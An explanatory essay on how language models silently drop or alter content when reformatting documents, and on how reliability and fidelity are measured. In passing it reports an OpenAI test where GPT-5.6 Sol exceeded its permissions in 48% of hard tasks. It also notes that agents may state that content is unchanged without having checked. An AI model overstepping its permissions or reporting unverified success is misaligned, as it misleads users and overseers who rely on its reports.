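# Capable but unreliable AI: silent content loss in document work, and how far to trust the result

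## How a language model turns one document into another

An employee gives a 30-page Word report to a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of writing, and asks it to put the report into the company's house style and change nothing else. The report contains 240 items that a person could check: figures, names, dates and conditions. A few minutes later the new version arrives with matching headings, aligned tables and correct page numbers. In the original, payment was due within 30 days if the buyer had accepted the goods, but the new version omits the condition about acceptance. The other 239 items survived, and nothing in the new version shows that a condition is missing.

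The company and its report are invented and the numbers are illustrative, but errors of this kind do happen. This one is odd because a system that could draft such a report from scratch lost a clause in a task that takes hardly any thought.

Many people now use AI for this kind of work. In Pew Research Center's *Workers’ experience with AI chatbots in their jobs* (2025), 52% of the US workers who had used chatbots on the job had edited written content with them, and 40% had summarised documents or meetings. Because 69% of all workers had never used a chatbot at work or had not heard of anyone doing so, that 40% comes to about one worker in eight. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31% of workers surveyed in March 2026 had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information. The difference between the two results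 is not a growth rate, because Pew asked about chatbots and the Census Bureau asked about AI of any sort, but the practice has very likely spread.

People often use language models to work on existing text. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarising research on ChatGPT use up to the middle of 2025, reports that 40% of work-related messages concern writing, and that about two-thirds of those writing messages ask for existing text to be edited, critiqued or summarised. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 about ten kinds of task. Among those whose job includes reading work documents, 39% used AI for it. Across all ten tasks, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI warns against treating the amount of editing as a measure of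 quality. It doesn't measure checking either, since workers may leave an output unchanged whether or not they have read it carefully.

### Tokens and the context window

A language model handles text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and how text is divided depends on the model and the language. *Tokens*, a set of notes from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, splits "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens: "She", "loves", "ice", the hyphen and "cream". In ordinary English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words.

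At 450 words a page, the 30-page report has 13,500 words, or about 18,000 tokens, with one checkable item every 75 tokens on average. Page counts are a less precise way to estimate length in tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with 500 pages or more, whereas OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages. By those conversions, the report could be anywhere from 12,000 to just over 19,000 tokens long.

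The model writes its answer one token at a time. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of them, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer sequence. If x stands for everything the model received and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer, then each step picks the next token yₜ from the distribution

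P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

that is, from the probabilities given the input and everything written up to that point. Some models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. These do not appear as answer text, but they come about in the same way and count as output.

A model also copies text by generating it. To reproduce the sentence about payment, it generates "within", then "30", then "days", rather than transferring the sentence whole as a word processor would. Each word comes out right because the original sentence, which is part of x, makes that word by far the most probable continuation. After "days", the candidates include a full stop and the word "if", and the original should make "if" the more probable. Reproducing the whole report takes about 18,000 such steps.

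Everything the model can draw on during those steps has to fit into its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. The window includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, any earlier messages, the attached documents and images, and the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response. The report takes up 18,000 tokens as input and another 18,000 as output, which is less than 4% of such a window, so lack of room does not explain the missing condition.

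### From the file to the context window

The employee uploaded a Word file, which is a ZIP archive of smaller files written in a markup language called XML. One holds the main text, others hold the headers and footers, and another holds the footnotes. Word assembles these files into the pages on the screen. Before a language model can process the report, other software has to turn the files into tokens, and this is the first of several steps at which content can go missing.

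Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes two ways to give a document file to a language model. One is to render the pages as pictures for a model that can interpret images. The other is to run an extractor, a program that pulls out the file's text and strings it together, often with simple marks for headings and table cells. Extraction dominates in practice, which Li attributes to its cost, about a hundredth that of rendering. An extractor's design determines which parts of the file it includes and how it orders text that appears side by side on the page. Chat assistants use their own extraction software, and their makers do not document how it works.

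The makers' published documentation shows that how a file reaches the model depends on its type. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, its assistant Claude receives only the text of a Word file, not the embedded pictures. For a PDF, Anthropic converts each page into an image and gives the model both the image and the extracted text. ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's assistant, extracts the text from text documents, but for a spreadsheet the model normally writes a Python program, which the system runs to process the file. The same report can therefore reach the same model as two different inputs if it is saved as a Word file and as a PDF.

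The software then places the extracted text in the context window, in full if the document is short but only in part if it is too long. OpenAI's guide for ChatGPT Enterprise, which assumes models with a 128,000-token window, sets the limit for uploaded documents at 110,000 tokens. If a single document is longer than that, the system places its first 110,000 tokens in the window and keeps the rest only in a search index, from which it retrieves passages that seem to match the user's request. OpenAI notes that this works better for specific questions than for summarising very large documents. A successful upload therefore does not mean that the whole text is in the window. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* allows text documents of up to two million tokens, many times what the Enterprise guide allows into the window. A 30-page report is well below all of these limits.

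### Writing it all again, or changing one place

Once the text is in the window, there are two quite different ways to produce a changed document. Take two lines from the report:

```
The supplier delivers 400 units by 12 May.
Payment falls due within 30 days if the buyer has accepted the goods.
```

The user wants the delivery date moved to 12 June. In regeneration, the model writes the whole text out again, token by token, with the change in it:

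```
The supplier delivers 400 units by 12 June.
Payment falls due within 30 days if the buyer has accepted the goods.
```

The second line looks untouched, but it is new text that happens to match the old. In a patch edit, the model writes only an instruction:

```
find:          by 12 May
replace with:  by 12 June
```

Ordinary software then makes the replacement in the file. The model never outputs the line about payment, so that line stays exactly as it was.

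The main developers offer tools for both patching a document and writing it out in full. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents a command that replaces one string with another and a second command that creates a file from text the model supplies. The old string must match the file exactly, including spaces, and Anthropic tells developers to return an error if the string is absent or occurs more than once. A patch aimed at the wrong words will therefore often fail with an error, but a patch can still put the wrong text, such as an incorrect date, in the right place. In OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the model proposes a diff, a list of lines to remove and lines to add, and the developer's software applies it to the file. OpenAI advises developers to steer the model towards "minimal, targeted edits rather than huge rewrites".

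Both tools were developed around computer code, which is stored in plain text files. Office documents are harder to edit because the text is inside the archive, where a simple search and replace can't reach it. A model can work around this by writing a short program that opens the Word file, changes the style of every heading and saves the file. This counts as a patch edit because the sentences stay in place. In a chat without file tools, however, the model can only reply with text, so it has to regenerate a report to reformat it. The patch above takes about a dozen tokens, while regenerating the example report takes 18,000.

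The last step is to save the result. A regeneration produces a long string of tokens, and a program has to build a Word file or a PDF from it. The program sets the headings, draws the table borders and numbers the pages equally well for any text it receives, without checking the original. This step gives the employee's new report its tidy look, and the report would look just as tidy with all 240 items.

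### Agents and harnesses

So far the model has received one request and given one answer, but agents are doing more and more document work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, defines an agent in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* as a model plus everything around it that lets it act as well as respond. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results.

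The model itself still only generates text. Some of that text is a command, such as "open this file", and software called the harness executes the command, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. Sources differ somewhat on what "harness" covers. Hugging Face uses the word only for this loop and counts the standing instructions and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* applies it to the whole software environment around a model, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses a similarly broad definition. The broad sense is more useful for document work, so here the harness is the software that gives a model its files, tools and instructions and runs it as an agent.

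A run on the 30-page report might go as follows. The harness gives the model the employee's request and the file's location. The model writes a short program to extract the text, and the harness runs it and adds the resulting 18,000 tokens to the window. The model then writes either a second program that restyles the existing file or a complete new version, perhaps one chapter at a time. The harness saves the result. The model may or may not then open the new file and inspect it.

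Each of these turns adds to the history in the context window, and a long job with many files can fill even a large one. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the earlier part of the history with a shorter summary and the agent continues from there. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long conversations and agent work. On its paid plans, the Claude app does this automatically for users who have switched on code execution.

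The harness therefore has a lot of influence over what happens to a document. The same model may regenerate the report in a chat window but patch it when it has file-editing tools. The employee sees the request and the finished file, and may not know which method the model used. The model usually adds a closing message, such as "The report is now in house style and the content is unchanged." It generates this message one token at a time from whatever is in the context window, and can do so even if no program has compared the new file with the original.

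## Capability and reliability are different properties

Some users describe language models as "super clever but super stupid", which mixes up capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do on a kind of task, at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does that, and how bad its failures are. A model that reformats the 30-page report without error on Monday and drops the condition about acceptance on Tuesday is capable of the job but not reliable at it.

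Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet fit AI agents. It requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and agent work has none of these. Reformatting comes closer than most agent work to meeting these requirements, because any missing or changed item among the 240 counts as a failure. But nobody can list all the documents and instructions that employees will give a model.

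### Four parts of reliability

Lacking a formal definition of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues took four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They devised twelve measures for them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consistency means that the same request, under the same conditions, brings the same result. To measure it, the researchers run each task several times, work out the share of successful runs, p, and score the task as

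(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three. The formula measures only repeatability, so a weak system can be perfectly consistent. Other measures compare an agent's actions and costs across runs.

Robustness is how well a model's success rate holds up when circumstances change slightly. The researchers reword a request without altering its meaning, change the format of dates and field names, or make a tool time out. They then divide the success rate after the change by the original rate and cap the result at 1. As an invented example, suppose a model keeps all 240 items in 90% of runs when the employee writes "put this into house style" and in 72% when the employee writes "apply our template". Its robustness to rewording is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8.

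Predictability is whether one can tell when a failure is likely. After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence that it succeeded. Calibration measures how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination measures whether successes receive higher ratings than failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which three results in ten are wrong. The Brier score combines both aspects by averaging (c − y)² over all tasks, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers subtract this average from 1. An agent that is 95% confident in a report adds 0.9025 to the sum of squared errors if the report is missing a clause, and 0.0025 if it is intact.

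The researchers use "safety" narrowly to mean severity, or how much harm a failure does. They calculate it by multiplying the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98, even if one of the breaches deleted a shared drive. Because averages hide rare disasters, the researchers leave severity out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. In a document, a lost heading number takes a few seconds to fix, while a lost payment condition could do much more harm.

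### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two existing sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

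The researchers ran each agent on each task five times and also tried five rewordings of every request. They turned off random token sampling where a model's settings allowed it. Results still differed between runs, because small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change an answer.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, as agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

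The results on predictability matter most to anyone deciding what to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some of the newest models got worse. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, a recent model's stated confidence is therefore a more accurate estimate of how often it fails, but is no more useful for identifying which tasks it failed. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke fewer rules overall. The most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

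The study shows that accuracy can rise for two years without a similar gain in consistency. It does not provide a failure rate for document work. Neither set of tasks tests whether a long text stays intact when converted, the team used one harness for each set, and a language model judged the severity of errors.

### Once in five tries, or every time

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, so high enough capability would bring reliability with it. They argue that reliability still needs separate study because current models are far from that limit. Some arithmetic shows how much consistency can vary when accuracy is less than perfect.

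If a model succeeds on a single try with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that it succeeds in all k tries is

pᵏ.

Researchers write these as pass@k and pass^k. For five tries they come to:

| Success on one try | At least once in 5 | All 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
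| 95% | over 99.99% | 77.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95.1% |

The relevant column depends on the work. A mathematician looking for a proof can discard four failed attempts and keep the one that works, but a company that sends out five reports needs all five to be right.

The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Suppose two models both succeed on 80% of attempts across a hundred different reports. Model A has an 80% chance on any report, so the table applies to it. Model B always succeeds on the same 80 reports and always fails on the other 20, perhaps because those contain footnotes. For Model B both figures are 80%, and running a failed report again never helps. Model B is much easier to work with, because once someone notices the footnotes, the company can handle those 20 reports differently.

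The same multiplication applies to a job with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and needs 20 steps, the chance of a run without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This figure is exact if each step has a 95% chance of going right given that all the earlier ones did, but real runs can do better or worse. One badly extracted file may spoil many steps at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% would be flawless. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, so a failed step need not ruin the job. But if steps become harder as the history in the context window grows, the result falls below 36%. Rabanser and colleagues still list how errors accumulate over long runs as an open research question.

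The example report is intact only if all 240 of its items survive regeneration. Suppose, for illustration, that each item has a 99.9% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all 240 survive is then 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79%, so roughly one report in five loses or changes something. To keep 99% of reports intact, the model could lose or change only about one item in 24,000. In practice, losses are unlikely to be independent, since a dropped table takes all its figures with it. For the same average loss, clustered losses leave more reports intact but do more damage to the rest.

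### The jagged frontier

So far, reliability has meant how much results vary between repeated tries at one task. Performance also varies between tasks that look alike, which is usually called the jagged frontier. The name comes from an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They described the limit of what AI can do as a jagged line, with some tasks inside it and others outside, even though they seem equally hard to a person.

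The experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After a baseline task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants developed a new product in a series of 18 tasks that suited the model. The others used figures and interviews to work on a business case that the researchers had picked because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities.

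On the 18 product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers 30% to 34% higher. But on the business case, 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting, a drop of 19 percentage points across both AI groups. Consultants with AI also finished the case sooner, and graders found their recommendations more coherent (6.9 and 7.3 out of ten, against 5.9 without AI), even among recommendations that were wrong.

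GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. It also had only one task outside the frontier, deliberately chosen to be there, so it can't show how much of a consultant's work lies outside it. Its lasting finding is that professionals doing familiar work could not tell from the task that the tool would mislead them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) has since put the problem into an economic model, in which a system can be very good on average and still hard to use productively because users cannot easily infer where it is weak.

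### From hard problems to easy ones

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Two months earlier, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had presented a test on which that summer's leading models did badly. Its 85 items include counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo and listing the labels that a tangled rope passes as it crosses a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

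These models did not include the one behind the prime-number results, and the researchers had designed the items to defeat any system that takes in a picture only once. In a four-task comparison by the software vendor Improvado, Astra caught all three errors that the testers had planted in a spreadsheet but mistook a year for an ID. One small error in a vendor's test doesn't establish a failure rate, but this kind of error matters in a report full of figures.

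An employee who trusts Astra with the report because it can do number theory assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so whatever solves a harder problem can also solve an easier one. The employee also assumes that reformatting is easier than number theory, and that a system that can do a task will do it.

The model does solve hard problems. But while the "at least once" column of the table is the right measure for a proof, the report should be judged by the "all 5 times" column.

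The picture test contradicts the idea of a single scale of difficulty, because models that excel at reasoning and code do worse than people at counting. The idea can fail even when the harder task contains the easier one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a small network that learned to make a prediction that depended on a certain sum. The network learned only a patchy version of the sum, which accounted for part of the errors in its predictions. This was a toy task, and large models may learn differently, but the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a model that does advanced work well must have mastered the basics.

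Reformatting may be easier only for people. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for an AI. A person reformatting the report can leave its 240 items alone, for example, while a model that regenerates the report has to write every one of them again. It is therefore unfair to call the model stupid for dropping one clause. But the employee's argument still fails, because the fact that a task is easy for the employee is no reason to expect a good result from the model.

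A model that is capable of a task may not do it reliably. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each report right, it can do the job, but it will get five reports in a row right only about a third of the time.

People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant lawyer may be hopeless with spreadsheets, and a tired typist can skip a clause without leaving a trace, just as a model can. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the research, reports that human experts, though far from perfectly calibrated, typically know where their competence ends, and that current models demonstrably do not. This difference is probably narrowing as models' calibration improves, but the GAIA results on discrimination suggest that it still holds for open-ended work. Colleagues also learn one another's weak spots over years of working together, and users have no such experience with a new model.

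A stronger objection is that the gaps close with each generation, and many do. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, leading systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the model a step change in solving novel environments. Some parts of reliability have improved as quickly. OpenAI built a test of whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the picture test, and these may well do better on it.

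It is therefore unwise to assume either that a particular failure will last or that it will go away once engineers start working on it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how researchers in 2022 beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in the world, with a predictable series of moves that made it commit a blunder no amateur would make. Two years later, engineers had still not made it robust against such attacks. For someone with a report to convert, the general state of the frontier matters much less than how well the current version of the model, in the harness at hand, handles similar documents, and a new release can change that performance.

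Collections of silly AI answers don't help us find out how reliable a system is. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, asks why people gather them. Someone who asks a chatbot how many Rs there are in "strawberry" already knows, and is hoping for a wrong answer to laugh at and pass on. Sarkar argues that the wrong answer is the correct one in that setting, because it gives the person what they came for, and that a repaired chatbot would disappoint them. His essay interprets examples from late 2024 and does not measure how people behave, but he gives researchers sound advice not to use such answers as rhetorical devices, since that can undermine concern about genuine failures. For example, people can easily turn a joke about spelling into a reason not to worry about AI taking anyone's job.

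The jokes are also a skewed sample of AI errors. People share an answer when it is obviously absurd, like the advice to eat one small rock a day. The report without its payment condition looks sensible, so nobody would think to share it.

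## What counts as silent content loss

The missing payment condition is an error only because the employee asked for the same report in a new style, so everything in the old version belonged in the new one. If the employee had asked for a one-page summary, the model would have had to drop most of the 240 items, and leaving out the condition might have been sensible.

Reformatting, converting, merging and proofreading are preservation tasks, which must keep all the content. Summarising is a selection task, which requires leaving things out. Huidrom and Belz (2023) make much the same distinction in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*. They say that when the input determines the output, everything in the input must reappear, except in tasks such as summarising that need only the relevant parts. Loss is harder to establish in a selection task.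 According to *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022), each word in a translation or a transcript can usually be matched to its source, so comparing the two reveals a gap. Conversations contain a lot that a summary doesn't need, so a sentence missing from the summary may have been left out by mistake or for good reason.

Many requests mix the two. "Tidy this up and cut the repetition" asks for selection among the repeated passages and preservation everywhere else.

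### Omission, alteration and addition

Huidrom and Belz compared 15 schemes for labelling errors in generated text, ten of them for machine translation, and found almost complete agreement on three basic types. They define an omission as an error fixed by adding something to the output, an addition as one fixed by removing something, and a substitution as one fixed by replacing something. Substitution is close to alteration as defined in this reference, where content is still present but its meaning, value or structure has changed.

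Content loss covers omission and alteration, but not invention. An invented clause about late fees can do just as much harm, but a reader can see it and ask where it came from. To ask about a missing clause, the reader has to think of it first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models review lists with planted errors, and the models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. An altered figure is visible too, but "60 days" looks as plausible as "30 days" to a reader who doesn't remember the original.

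Whether a loss counts as omission or alteration depends partly on how finely you divide the content. Losing the condition is an alteration if the whole payment sentence is one item, but an omission if the deadline and the condition are separate items, as in the example report. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) separated the two by counting elements such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe before and after editing. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted content that stayed in place. Counting headings and table rows would therefore miss much of what the strongest models get wrong.

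Truncation is the omission of everything after a certain point. The reader can see it if the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence, but probably can't if the text ends neatly after chapter 6 of 7.

Models also lose qualifiers, the words that limit a statement. A clinical grading rubric in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts "antibiotic given" as an omission if the source names the drug and its dose. Other qualifiers express doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentioned chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. Most of the models tested in the paper raised a text's certainty more often than they lowered it.

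A document can lose structure while keeping all its words. A spreadsheet formula can turn into the number it last produced, which stays correct until someone changes an input. A link can become plain text, and a deletion that a colleague only proposed can become final. Structural losses can also remove text. Li found that extractors for Word files drop footnotes, endnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. Formatting can itself be content. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested how well a model could list the requirements that formatting marked out in 76 real documents. The model scored 0.690 when the conversion preserved the formatting cues and 0.075 when it received plain text, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both complete and correct lists.

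### Counting what survived

A simple measure of fidelity is

fidelity = required items that survive unchanged / all required items.

The employee's new report scores 239/240, or 99.6%. Researchers use a similar measure called recall, which *LongRecall* (2025) defines as the share of facts in a reference set that the output covers. Recall is looser, because an output can cover a fact in different words. Additions don't affect either measure. A report with all 240 items and ten invented ones would score 100%, so additions need a separate count.

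The score depends on what goes on the list. In *ReqGenX* (2026), language models broke software requirements documents into small statements and built new documents from them. Between 23.5% and 84.2% of the source content survived. Some of the lost content was redundant or too vague to act on, and leaving it off the list would have raised these figures. Partial losses also complicate scoring. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes a summary that mentioned a patient's low-salt diet but omitted the foods she was avoiding, and leaves open how to score the degree of loss. Under the "unchanged" rule, any partial loss counts in full.

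The list of items to check has to come from the source, before anyone looks at the result. Suppose a checker compares every figure, name, date and condition in the new report with the old one. All 239 match, so the checker records 100%, but the list never included the payment condition because the new report had left it out. A checker who does notice the omission may still decide, having seen the finished report, that the condition never mattered much.

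Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested the value of such a list on clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. They paired each complete note with a copy missing one fact, and measured how often a model scored the damaged copy lower, where guessing gives 50%. The best judge that read each note as a whole was right 53% to 65% of the time. A pipeline that first listed the facts from the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked the note for each one was right 79% of the time. A single prompt that listed the facts with the note visible also improved detection, so the gain came from listing and checking, not just from hiding the note.

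Another person's version of the document is a poor substitute for the source. When Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. A list made by a model needs checking too. The models in Chen and colleagues' study were much better at judging whether a word belonged to a set than at writing out the whole set, although they had no time to reason first. Fox and colleagues had other models review the lists from their extraction step, and this process recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down.

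### Why overall similarity misses a changed digit

Comparing the two texts as wholes takes less work but can miss serious errors. If "30 days" becomes "80 days" in a report of 13,500 words, 99.99% of the words still match. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe, where changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins the dish but changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference, though both are small edits to the text. They therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 types of document and used these programs to compare documents with their originals after models had made and undone a series of edits. The best general method they tried was to ask GPT-5.4 to rate how equivalent two versions were, and its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in those scores on the harder cases.

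Embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, capture numerical details poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a test of numerical detail where guessing gives 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, similarity scores correlated more strongly with how numbers were written than with their values.

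Word matching has the opposite problem with summaries, which express the same fact in new words. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one complete and one lacking a particular reason, qualification, quantity or similar detail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exact matching separated the pairs at 0.512, and counting the fact's words in the summary at 0.609. Their own method changes the fact in the source, leaves the summary alone, and calculates

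Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the summary S, given the original source X or the changed source X′. If the summary mentions "three quarters" and the source now has "two thirds", the summary becomes less probable and Δ is large. If the summary lacks the figure, Δ should be small. Averaged over several replacements, this scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models. A simpler version with one replacement fell to about 0.6 after a correction for harmless rewording, so much of the signal came from wording rather than meaning. The method also needs someone to name the fact to be tested.

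### Which items a summary has to keep

In a preservation task, every item is required, and an item's importance affects only how much harm its loss does. A summary requires a decision about what belongs in it, and current research treats that decision separately from whether the summary includes the item. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a true omission in a medical summary as a source sentence that is important and not covered. A strong model labels importance using a human-written summary as a guide, and a cheaper model estimates both importance and coverage when no such summary exists.

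*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead learns what is important from what clinicians included in their past summaries. The researchers labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions as directly included in the clinician's own summary (5.9%), indirectly reflected in it (30.5%) or absent (63.5%). A model trained on these labels ranks the sentences of a new admission, and a language model checks whether the top 100 appear in the AI-written summary. Two clinicians reviewed the leading candidate omissions for 25 admissions. Counting those that at least one clinician confirmed, there were an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance. If clinicians routinely left out something important, a system trained this way will learn to rank that information low.

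Importance can also be a matter of degree. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. They combine the ratings into a weight and calculate

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the facts.

In an invented example, four facts have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A summary that misses any one of them has a plain recall of 75%. Its weighted recall is 50% if it misses the first fact and 87.5% if it misses the last.

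The weights depend on how reliably importance is judged. Two models that graded the same clinical details for Fox and colleagues agreed barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.662. The criteria for importance should therefore be written down in advance, along with the list.

### From items to documents

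At the illustrative loss rate of 0.1% per item used earlier, about one report in five was damaged. At 0.5%, a report has 240 × 0.005 = 1.2 expected losses, and if these are again independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁴⁰ ≈ 70%.

Average fidelity is 99.5%, but only three in ten reports are intact. About 36% have one loss, 22% have two and 12% have three or more.

Now suppose the items sit in 20 tables of 12, and each table has a 0.5% probability of being lost whole and is otherwise kept intact. The expected loss is still 1.2 items per report, but the chance that a report loses anything falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

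| In 1,000 reports (illustrative) | Independent losses | Whole tables lost |
|---|---|---|
| Items lost | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Damaged reports | 700 | 95 |
| Items lost per damaged report | 1.7 | 12.6 |

Real losses seem to be closer to the right-hand column. Laban and colleagues found that models often got through an edit and its reversal almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These failures accounted for about 80% of all the damage, so you can't tell from the item rate alone how many documents are safe to send. Bedi and colleagues measure omissions as a share of each document because, they argue, one missing sentence shouldn't fail a whole long note. For a contract, where one missing condition can be expensive, the share of documents with any loss is more useful.

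### When a loss is silent

A loss is silent if the system does not report it and someone who reads only the result cannot see it. If clause 8 is dropped, for example, the reader can see that the numbers jump from 7 to 9, unless the software renumbers the clauses automatically.

Removing a repeated fact is a less clear case. Suppose the report gives the delivery date in chapter 2 and again in an annex, and the model drops the second mention as a duplicate. The date is still in chapter 2, and in a summary this would be good editing. But the employee asked for no changes, so both mentions belong on the list, and the loss matters if the supplier receives only the annex. Such repetition is common. In the complete clinical notes that Fox and colleagues examined, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

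Rounding a contract's value from €1,248,300 to €1.25 million is an alteration in a reformatted report but usually harmless in a summary. It can mislead even in a summary if contracts of €1.25 million or more need the board's approval, because the rounded figure makes this contract appear to need it. The loss is silent in both documents because a round number looks natural.

A model asked to proofread the report might correct "recieved" inside a quotation from a customer's email. The request covered the employee's own prose, and a quotation should reproduce what the customer wrote. Huidrom and Belz categorize this as "Should Be Verbatim". Readers are even less likely to suspect the change because the corrected quotation looks better than the original.

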